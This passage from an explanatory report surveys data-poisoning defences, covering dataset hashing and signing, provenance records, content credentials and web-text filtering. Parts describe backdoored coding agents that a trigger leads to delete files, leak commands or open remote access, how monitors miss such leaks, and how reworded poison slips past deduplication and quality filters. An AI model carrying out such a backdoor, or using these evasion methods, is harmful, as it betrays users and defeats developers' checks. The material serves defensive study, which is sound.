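Tools that monitor the finished agent were no more dependable. A method that looks for unusual activity linked to recent changes in the parameters caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of legitimate customer-service tasks and all legitimate browsing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, used to judge the agents' actions, caught every leak in the browsing tests with no false alarms, but in the customer-service tests it caught none and flagged 89% of legitimate actions. Many jobs normally involve sending data to another server, so distinguishing a leak from a legitimate transfer requires understanding the job.

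### Coding agents

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so a backdoor in one lets an attacker do much more than produce bad text. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), a paper that shares three authors with the post, measured how much poisoning such an attack takes.

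The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the result as a useful free model. The researchers used about 2,400 clean coding traces and two Qwen models small enough to run on ordinary computers. When a trigger appeared in something the agent read, the agent was supposed to delete the user's files, leak the user's commands or open the computer to remote control.

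The researchers set the number of poisoned traces as a percentage of the number of clean ones. In a preliminary test of one of the three harmful actions, the attack never worked at 10% or less on code projects unlike those in the training data, so the main comparisons used 25% and 50%. On unfamiliar projects, the attack worked in 33% to 63% of tests at 25%, and in 84% to 95% at 50%. Because the researchers also added a clean counterpart for each poisoned trace, a quarter of all training examples were poisoned at the 50% setting. The publisher of the dataset or the model can reach that share, but a stranger who slips a few files into someone else's dataset can't.

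These results seem hard to reconcile with *Malice in Agentland*, where Boisvert and colleagues found that 100 poisoned traces were enough, since 10% here is already about 240 traces. One likely reason is that they tested their agents on the same kinds of task as in training, and the *Kerkoporta* backdoor also had some success on familiar tasks at low poison rates. The models and training methods differed too. Companies usually buy traces of their own kind of work, so their situation is probably closer to that of *Malice in Agentland*, where the agents were more vulnerable.

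The poisoned traces included reasoning in which the agent openly acknowledged the trigger and the harmful command, and a defender could search for it. Without those passages, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Anyone who inspects the reasoning in a dataset therefore has a reasonable chance of noticing this version of the attack, though Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a model learned to misbehave while its reasoning looked innocent.

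Testing the finished model's ability would not reveal the backdoor. Poisoning made both models somewhat worse at coding, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired much of the damage and left the backdoor intact. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on one benchmark, above the clean model's 31.0%, while the attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

### Real data or generated data

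The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to prefer real data to generated data, or to give real data more weight, because generating data can introduce bias. Few developers of language models or agents could follow this strictly, given how much they rely on data from teacher models. In the same guidance, the Centre also recommends using generated data as a substitute for sensitive records.

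The best-known argument for the advice is model collapse, the loss of quality when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that mentions it at the same rate writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and a model trained only on those documents cannot learn about it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training of this kind with a small language model. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

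Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't throw away their old data. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose someone estimates an average from a batch of measurements, generates a new batch from the estimate, estimates again, and so on, and let eᵢ be the random error that batch i adds. If each batch replaces the last, then

estimateᵢ = estimateᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

If every batch stays in the pool, the new one makes up only 1/i of it, and the rest averages out to the previous estimate, so

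estimateᵢ = estimateᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ/i

When each error has variance σ², the total variance after n rounds is nσ² in the first case and σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) in the second. After ten rounds, the totals are 10σ² and 1.55σ², and the second never exceeds 1.65σ² for any number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression and found matching results in small language models.

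Their argument deals with random errors, which partly cancel out, unlike a teacher's consistent errors. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues analysed training sets with a fixed share of flawed generated data and found that even 1% could stop additional data from improving the model. Developers can limit such errors by keeping only examples they can check, such as code that passes its tests or mathematics with a known answer. But checking the answer does not rule out a hidden trait, and an agent can complete its task correctly while also leaking the customer's address.

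Developers therefore have strong reason to keep a good stock of real data, especially for rare subjects. Real data is less useful as protection against tampering, because anyone can publish a web page, whereas a developer who generates examples in-house knows which model wrote them and what instructions it had. A buyer of generated data usually doesn't know this, and should at least get the name and version of the teacher model. Without them, the buyer can't tell whether teacher and student share a base model, or which datasets to recheck if the teacher later turns out to be poisoned.

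## Recording where data came from and proving it has not changed

A buyer often has to take a supplier's word for where a dataset came from. Cryptography can show whether that statement, or the data itself, has changed since the supplier published it, but not whether the statement was true. This check is enough to stop split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces the content at a web address listed in the dataset. It does much less against a page that was malicious from the start.

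### A hash for every file

The most common cryptographic hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing one letter produces an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can recompute its code, but there is no known practical way to build a second file with the same code. Trying files at random would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

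Suppose a curator publishes a list of bird pictures. One entry gives an address on a birdwatcher's website, the caption "grey heron", and the picture's hash, which begins 7c1e. A year later the birdwatcher stops paying for the domain, and a stranger registers it and puts a picture of a drone at the same address. A downloader's program fetches the new picture, computes a hash that begins b094, and discards the picture because the hash doesn't match the one in the list.

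Hashes only help if the download program checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of celebrity faces, already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could verify them. The researchers have since added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the download requests they recorded.

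A match proves only that the downloader has the same picture the curator had. If the birdwatcher had posted a poisoned picture before the curator first visited, every later download would pass the check.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M, a collection of captioned images, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. That is a large loss compared with the 0.02% to 0.79% of images that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought in the datasets studied. Strict checking may still be worthwhile, since 1,000 swapped images were enough to manipulate a model.

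Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, would let a downloader keep most of the harmless pictures. But attackers can craft a poisoned picture with the expected perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends that curators periodically download their own lists again, review whatever has changed, and remove or flag it. A downloader could also keep altered pictures from domains whose owner has not changed. This would preserve many harmlessly altered pictures, but it would also admit pictures from hacked sites.

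### Signing the list and logging it in public

An attacker who breaks into the curator's website can replace the hashes along with the addresses. A digital signature lets users detect this. The curator uses software that combines a secret key with the list to produce a signature, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact list.

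One signature can cover any number of files if it signs a list of their hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that works this way. The format was designed for models, but the signed list can include datasets too. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that everyone who revises a dataset sign their own revision, and that signatures use methods that should withstand quantum computers.

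A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the list. That person could be a thief, or a dishonest curator who signs two versions and sends the poisoned one to a single customer. Both versions would pass the signature check.

A public append-only log makes this kind of trick visible. The curator enters each signed list in the log, and customers accept only lists that appear there. Google (2025) explains that Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, logs signatures publicly so that anyone can look for signatures on malicious files. A curator who watches the log will also notice an entry made with a stolen key. Carlini and colleagues propose similar logs for web-scale datasets, modelled on those that already record website security certificates.

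Most of these logs use a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Altering or deleting any old entry changes the root, so outsiders who saved an earlier root can detect tampering by the operator. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes. For 400 million entries, that is 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

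Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so an operator who may need to delete personal data can store it elsewhere and log only its hashes. But someone could recover a phone number from its hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the operator keeps the value secret and deletes it with the record.

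### Tying each training run to its data

A lineage record links a trained model to the data, code and settings that produced it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what it should contain:

- the hash of each dataset version and the rules for sampling from it
- the version of the training code and the software it ran on
- the settings, random seeds and type of hardware
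- the start and end times, and the hashes of the training log and the finished model

The developer signs the record and attaches it to the model's hash, so nobody can present it as the record of a different model.

Suppose a supplier announces in June that an intruder altered version 12 of a dataset. A developer with lineage records can search for that version's hash and find the three models trained on it, instead of having to suspect every model trained since the intrusion. Most organisations lack such records, according to Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing datasets by compact fingerprints when keeping full copies is impractical.

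Data version control tools handle much of the routine record-keeping by giving each version of a dataset its own identifier. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system called LIFEDATA that also keeps versions of the labels and information about who assigned them. A developer who discovers a dishonest labeller can use this record to find everything else that person labelled.

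Ordinary experiment trackers log training runs too, but usually without signatures, so an outsider cannot tell whether someone edited the log later. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a stricter system built at Intel. The system hashes everything that enters and leaves each processing step, signs the result inside a protected area of the processor, and includes the hash of the previous step's record. Changing an early record would therefore break the chain. The system slowed training by less than 8%, but it was tested only on fine-tuning fairly small models, and its protection did not fully extend to graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large ones.

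A record of this kind still depends on the developer reporting the data honestly. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to let outsiders check. During training, their software logs a hash of each batch of data and fingerprints of the model before and after each update. It also replays a random sample of updates to confirm that the declared data produces the recorded result. If a developer makes k undeclared updates and the software replays each with probability p, the chance that the replays miss all of them is

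(1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the replays have a 99% chance of missing a single undeclared update and an 8% chance of missing all of 250. The fingerprints are meant to catch some of what the replays miss. The system slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The practical version relies on disguised software and assumes that the developer cannot alter it, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the computer.

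Under the joint guidance, developers should verify their stored data at the start of every training run, and abort the run and audit the database if the check fails. The check detects only tampering that happens after the data is collected.

### Pages with no trusted original

Hashing a crawl when it arrives can reveal only later changes on the developer's own servers, because ordinary web pages have no trusted first version to compare against. The amount a page has changed is also a poor guide to tampering, since a news site may replace its whole front page in a day.

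One substitute is to accept a claim only if many independent sites carry it. Carlini and colleagues suggested this for captioned pictures, and the joint guidance recommends it for all crawled data. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. But if the rule requires 20 sites and a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker could meet it for $200 a year, and the Pravda network, with about 150 sites, would easily pass.

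The rule is therefore only as good as the developer's ability to recognise sites that are not independent. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. For 150 sites, that is 9 when ρ is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5, and 1 when every site copies the same original. Nobody can measure ρ directly for a set of websites, but shared servers, similar registration dates and near-identical articles all suggest a common owner. Unfortunately, honest newspapers that print the same agency report also have near-identical articles.

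Comment spam is harder to handle because the attacker doesn't own the sites. A campaign like the one Graf and colleagues simulated could place the same claim on thousands of pages with different owners, and the rule would count this as overwhelming agreement. To avoid that, the developer would have to separate comments from the owner's text before counting. The rule also discards true statements that appear in only one place, such as a village's history or a new research result, so it removes the most from subjects with the least training data.

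Comparing snapshots over time helps with short-lived attacks. A developer could accept a passage only if it appears in two copies of a page made a month apart, which would remove most Wikipedia vandalism but also leave out recent material. Snapshots can also reveal a site that grows suspiciously fast, as the Pravda network's English-language site did in Common Crawl. Comparing snapshots doesn't catch false pages that stay online, such as the Russian state broadcaster's article about biological laboratories, which was in the crawl at least 17 times.

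Sites that publish their own snapshots can make them harder to time. If volunteers take Δ hours on average to detect a bad edit, and the copying program visits articles in random order over T hours, the share of articles protected from a single randomly timed edit is roughly

1 − Δ/T

Carlini and colleagues put Δ at 2.5 hours for the English Wikipedia, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. The remaining 10% is more fairly compared with the roughly one third of bad edits that last more than an hour, since an attacker can currently predict the copying time to within about an hour, than with the 6.5% success rate they estimated for well-timed edits today. That estimate was deliberately low and came from a different calculation.

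An attacker could get around random ordering by repeating the edit whenever a volunteer removes it. Covering the whole day would take about ten edits to the same article, which are far easier to notice than one. If Wikipedia delays the snapshot instead, only trusted editors' corrections should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text. Both methods rely on people looking for bad edits, so they work less well for neglected articles and smaller languages, and not at all for comments that nobody will remove.

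### Documents that travel with the data

Users cannot learn everything they need to know about a dataset from its files. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset have a datasheet, like those that come with electronic components. It records why the dataset exists, what it contains, who collected and labelled it, how they cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. For security, the most useful entries are the original sources and the names of everyone who could change the data.

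Dataset hubs have adopted a shorter version, the dataset card. A 2024 study by Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 cards on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Cards for popular datasets are therefore usually complete, though not necessarily accurate.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has checked such claims by tracing datasets to their sources. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial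 use.

These audits looked for legal problems rather than poisoning, but they matter for security too. Publishers evidently lose track of licence terms as they copy and merge datasets, and they can lose track of a compromised source in the same way.

Governments have begun to require some documentation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and any use of synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act also requires a summary. Outsiders can rarely verify these summaries by questioning the finished model, because it may have trained on a document it cannot reproduce. Shen and colleagues expect that pressure to check the summaries may have to come from data workers, suppliers or consumers who know one is wrong. A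 high-level summary is also too vague to show whether a model trained on version 12 or version 13 of a dataset.

### Content credentials

Content credentials record where an individual picture, video or document came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or editing program adds a record of who or what made the file and how it has changed, then signs the record together with a hash of the content. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, stress that a valid credential does not prove that the content is true. It identifies who signed the file, and users have to decide whether to trust the signer.

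Very few files on the web have credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running survey by the news industry's technical standards body, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other organisation, so for now credentials may be more useful for identifying AI-generated pictures than genuine photographs. A missing credential is not evidence that a picture is fake, because hardly any genuine pictures have one.

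Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record, and re-encoding a picture breaks the match with its hash, as it does for dataset lists. One of IPTC's 15 images had changed after signing and another had an expired certificate. Platforms may also ignore unsigned metadata, a different kind of provenance label. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a March 2026 study found that Instagram recognised some labelled pictures from Meta's image generator, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Support may improve, since C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

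Attackers can also forge credentials. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers who strip a file's credentials and sign it again with altered claims. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found several weaknesses in the standard itself. They replaced the timestamp on a signed image without setting off a warning. They also changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel phone, because the standard lets manufacturers leave some metadata outside the signature's protection.

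Stolen or misused keys are another problem. After someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, although a recent version fixed some of the faults they reported.

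A developer who collects pictures can still treat a valid credential from a known signer as one piece of evidence among several. Credentials are of little use for language models so far. Young and colleagues explain that C2PA can protect text only inside files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents, but most of a language model's training data comes from ordinary web pages.

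## Cleaning web text before training

A hash taken when a crawl arrives can show that nobody has altered the files since, but not that they were fit for training. Developers clean the data to make it fit, and they discard nearly all of it. Ettinger and colleagues began Dolma 3 with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, and 3.15 billion of them (1.2%) ended up in the final training mix. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built another open dataset, DCLM, by reducing 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion (1.6%).

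Developers chose these strict filters because they improve benchmark scores and cost very little, so the filters may not stop most poison. For Dolma 3, everything up to the removal of duplicates cost about $11,300, or less than five cents per million pages. A more careful check at one cent per thousand pages would have added $2.5 million.

### Quarantine

Downloaded files can harm the computers that process them, even before training begins. A PDF, an archive or a saved model can carry malware or exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Careful organisations therefore quarantine outside data on isolated machines, scan it automatically, and copy it to internal systems only after it passes.

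Text extraction should also be done in quarantine, because the extraction program has to open the hostile files. The extracted text is much safer, since plain text cannot run by itself. Data released from quarantine still needs cleaning, because malware scans don't check the text's meaning.

### One batch of pages

The table follows 10,000 typical crawled pages through the Dolma 3 pipeline, using the shares that Ettinger and colleagues report. The figures are rounded.

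| Step | What it removes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Spam and adult sites | 9,910 |
| Length rules | Very short and very long pages | 5,870 |
| Symbol rules | Pages with too few letters and digits | 3,660 |
| Repetition rules | Pages that keep repeating themselves | 2,400 |
| Line rules | Phrases such as "items in cart", and pages with little else | 2,130 |
| Language check | Pages not in English | 1,880 |
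| Sentence rules | Pages with many odd sentences | 1,520 |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 510 |
| Near-duplicates | Almost identical copies | 390 |
| Repeated passages | Long passages found elsewhere | 380 |
| Quality score | The lowest 40% in each topic | 230 |
| Sampling | Surplus pages, to balance topics | 125 |

Before these steps, a program extracts the text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies already extracted text, but it includes a lot of menus and other clutter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, got better models by extracting the text again with Trafilatura. Li and colleagues found that Resiliparse, which Dolma 3 also uses, gave similar results and ran eight times faster. Extraction matters for security because page code usually marks where the article ends and the comments begin, and plain text lacks those markers. Trafilatura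 has a setting that leaves comments out.

The address filter compares each page's address with lists of banned sites and words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million domains. Word lists need more care, because a rule against "sex" would also ban Essex. The newer pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) therefore uses three word lists. It rejects an address for words on the mildest list only if the address contains at least two of them. Address filters remove few pages, only 0.9% in Dolma 3. They are well suited to blocking known propaganda sites, but they don't catch newly registered domains or strangers' comments on respectable blogs.

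The rules on length, symbols and repetition remove three quarters of all pages. They should also catch crude poison, such as a page of mostly random characters, but they don't filter out false claims written in fluent prose.

Dolma 3's language check accounts for a small share of the removals in the table only because it runs after other rules, which had probably removed most foreign-language pages already. RefinedWeb's developers checked the language earlier and discarded about half of their documents at that step. Because a filter's share of the removals depends on its place in the order, it is a poor guide to how much the filter contributes.

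### Finding near-copies

Crawled web text contains many duplicates because crawlers revisit pages and websites copy one another. *Dolma* (2024) reports that removing repeated addresses alone cut the number of documents in the first version of its dataset by 53.2%. Identical texts are easy to find because they have identical hashes. Near-copies, such as one press release with two different footers, need a method called MinHash.

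MinHash treats a document as the set of all its five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents A and B is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. Instead, the program applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is s. The program repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the results into b bands of r hashes, and flags two documents if all r results match in at least one band. A given band matches with probability s^r, so the chance of flagging the pair is

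1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8. At a similarity of 0.75, one band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, and the chance that at least one of the 14 matches is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%. Dolma 3 uses 26 bands of 11, which is stricter:

| Similarity | Flagged with 14 bands of 8 | Flagged with 26 bands of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% |
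| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |

Rewording lowers the similarity quickly, because each changed word alters up to five of the five-word sequences being compared. A 100-word text has 96 sequences. Replacing every tenth word alters 50 of them, so the two versions share 46 of 146 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.32. With FineWeb's settings, the chance of flagging that pair is about 0.1%. An attacker who has a language model reword each copy can therefore expect most pairs to go undetected.

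Making many copies is riskier for the attacker than the formula suggests. FineWeb groups matches in chains, so if A matches B and B matches C, it keeps only one of the three. Among 1,000 versions with pairwise similarities of 0.5, each would match about 50 others by chance, and the chains would probably join nearly all of them into one group. Dolma 3 would be more likely to let these versions through, because it calculates the true similarity of flagged documents and discards false matches. This check protects legitimate pages that merely resemble each other, but it also helps someone who rewords spam.

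None of this affects planted comments, since the pages around them differ. Dolma 3 also searches for repeated passages within pages, but only passages of at least 500 bytes. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged very roughly 225 bytes. The same comment could appear on thousands of pages without triggering that rule. The researchers also found that a document-level duplicate filter did not change how many poisoned pages survived.

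Removing duplicates can help an attacker. When Dolma 3 finds several versions of a page, it keeps the most recently crawled one. If someone adds a comment to an old article between two crawls, the version with the comment replaces the clean one. Deduplication can also reduce a thousand identical copies of an accurate article to one while leaving 20 reworded versions of a false one.

Penedo and colleagues found by accident that removing duplicates across crawls can lower the quality of the remaining text. They removed duplicates across all 96 of their crawl releases, starting with the newest, and up to 90% of the text in the oldest releases disappeared. In one release from 2013, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, whereas a lot of spam appears only once.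 The team switched to removing duplicates within each release separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

### What a quality score measures

After removing duplicates, developers score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained to distinguish good examples from ordinary web text. Li and colleagues found that this step is the key to a good training set. DCLM keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the pages that reach this step, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). For Dolma 3, the bad examples were a sample of filtered web pages. The good examples were mainly chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so the classifier gives higher scores to text that reads like a helpful answer.

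The classifier, built with a tool called fastText, scores a page by averaging the evidence from its words and short phrases, without checking whether its claims are true. "Raw pork is safe to eat" and "raw pork is not safe to eat" therefore get almost the same score. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested a similar filter, modelled on the one used for GPT-3, and found that its scores did not correspond to how factual a news source was.

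Averaging over the whole page also hides short insertions. In one of Graf and colleagues' simulations, a comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed with a score of 0.003, about 300 times the threshold of 0.00001 for its topic. The threshold is so low because Dolma 3 sets one for each topic, at whatever level removes the bottom 40%.

A high quality score can also increase the effect of a poisoned page. Dolma 3 includes its highest-scoring pages more than once, up to seven times for the top 5% of a topic. An attacker who owns a website can write pages that look like clear answers to questions and check their scores with the published classifier. If repeats counted as much as separate documents, 36 such pages could have the same effect as 250. Nobody has tested whether repeats count that much, and the attacker still has to get the pages crawled.

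Popularity is another common substitute for quality, and it is easier to fake. For the earlier OLMo 2, the Allen Institute used only code from projects with at least two "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub, where any user can give a star. This filter removes abandoned student projects, but an attacker with two accounts could easily get past it.

### Rewriting pages with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. For each of four kinds of poisoned page, they took between 257 and 310 pages that had passed the quality filters. They split the pages into paragraphs and asked GPT-4o mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

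| Planted material | What had to survive | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Both | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | The exact repeat | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful request, followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against poison that depends on exact characters. For 250 gibberish documents to survive it, an attacker would need to get about 21,000 past the filters first. An attacker posting comments on randomly chosen crawled pages would need about 16 million pages, up from the earlier estimate of 190,000. Rewriting does little against planted opinions, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning, and it would probably also preserve a trigger that looks natural, such as a company's name.

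The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, usually without their trigger. Without the trigger, the attacker can't activate the harmful behaviour on demand, but the harmful text stays in the training data and could affect the model's ordinary behaviour. If it did, a developer would at least have a better chance of noticing the problem in normal tests.

Rewriting has drawbacks that filtering does not. The developer has to generate about as much text as the dataset contains, and every page takes on the tendencies and errors of the model that rewrote it, including any hidden traits. A page can also contain instructions aimed at the rewriting model. Rewriting seems most worthwhile for smaller collections or for pages that look suspicious.

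### Treating comments as a stranger's words

Graf and colleagues propose that developers stop treating a page as the work of one author. The extraction program could delete comments, or separate them from the article and filter them on their own. A false comment would then be scored for quality separately from the article. This looks practical because WordPress accounts for 85% of the pages with comments, and a program that recognises its layout would handle most of those pages.

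Deleting all comments would be a mistake, however, because the replies on a help forum are the useful part. Dolma 3's quality classifier was itself trained partly on Reddit replies. Developers also need the original page code, because extracted text no longer shows the boundary between article and comments. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, reused text that the DCLM team had already extracted from part of the crawl.

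The researchers also suggest flagging pages where anyone can post without an account, or giving them less weight. Even excluding all such pages would remove less than 1% of the crawl, far less than the length rules discard. But this would mostly affect small blogs, and it would not stop software that can register accounts. The researchers also propose treating user text that appears between two crawls as higher risk, which a developer can do only before deduplication discards the older copy.

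### Private and illegal material

Personal data is hard to filter because the same details, such as a person's name and employer, can be harmless in a conference paper and sensitive in a bank statement. For the academic PDFs in Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues therefore considered whether each document was of a type meant for the public. One language model read the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, another read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document, and rules combined their answers. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs at that stage. A medical record in an appendix on page 40 could still get through, since neither model read that far.

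Running a language model on even the beginning of every document is practical for 156 million PDFs, but much less so for billions of web pages. Word-based classifiers use less computation but miss more. The one that sorts Dolma 3's web pages by topic found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test sample.

Illegal images require a different method, because staff often may not lawfully view or keep them. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses with captions, included links to child sexual abuse material. He compared images with hashes of known abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 matches. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations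 and the Stanford team.

Sampling would have been nearly useless here. There were only 2,236 of these links among 5.5 billion, so a reviewer who checked a million at random would have had about a one in three chance of finding any. Matching images against known hashes works at this scale, but it finds only images that investigators have already catalogued. The matching also came too late for the image generators that developers had been training on the dataset for more than a year.

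### Removing a subject on purpose

Developers can also filter out accurate text because it contains dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with material related to biological weapons, using a public and fairly harmless set of questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filtered-out text.

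Their filter has two stages. A keyword search first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. This search used almost no computing power and let more than 91% of the pretraining documents skip the second stage. A classifier trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model then reads the flagged documents. Running it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For one version of the model, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining data.

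The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subject, scoring no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models still knew less than an unfiltered one. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and in these experiments even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid one of the best of them.

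Filtering does little for a model that can search the web, because a filtered model could still answer the questions when given the relevant passage. It also doesn't work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

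This is encouraging for defenders against poisoning only when they know what to look for. A keyword list works for a known subject, but an attacker can choose any subject. A developer could still use the two-stage design and reserve the more intensive checks for pages on subjects where false text would do the most harm, such as drug doses or commands for installing software.

A keyword filter used alone can remove a lot of harmless text. In a later part of the training data, the keywords flagged 9.36% of the documents, but the classifier rejected only 4.96%. By the classifier's judgement, nearly half of the documents that a keyword filter would have deleted were harmless.

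### What filters throw away by mistake

Every cleaning rule assumes something about what normal text looks like. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a rule that removes files whose lines are all about the same length. This rule can improve a collection of computer code, but it would also remove many poems. Penedo and colleagues tested an older rule that deletes every line without closing punctuation. It improved scores on one benchmark more than any other single rule they tried, and removed about 30% of all tokens.

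Some of these mistakes mainly affect particular groups. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used dataset whose makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. They estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian people. Quality classifiers can be biased in subtler ways. When Gururangan and colleagues used one to score articles from American school newspapers, those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

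Speakers of smaller languages also lose text when wrongly labelled pages outnumber the genuine ones, which can happen even with a low error rate. Suppose 100 pages in a million are in a certain language, and a language checker recognises all of them but also wrongly assigns 0.1% of the other pages to that language. The resulting collection has 100 genuine pages and about 1,000 wrong ones. This happens in practice. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had speakers check samples from 205 single-language collections taken from the web, and at least 15 of the collections contained no usable text.

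Stricter filtering can therefore cause security problems as well as social ones. If a filter removes most of the genuine text in a dialect or a small language, any fluent forgery written to pass the filter makes up a larger share of what the model learns from. Developers can check for this by sampling the text each filter removes, sorting it by language and dialect, and reading it with the help of people who speak them.

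## Detecting poisoned examples and where detection fails

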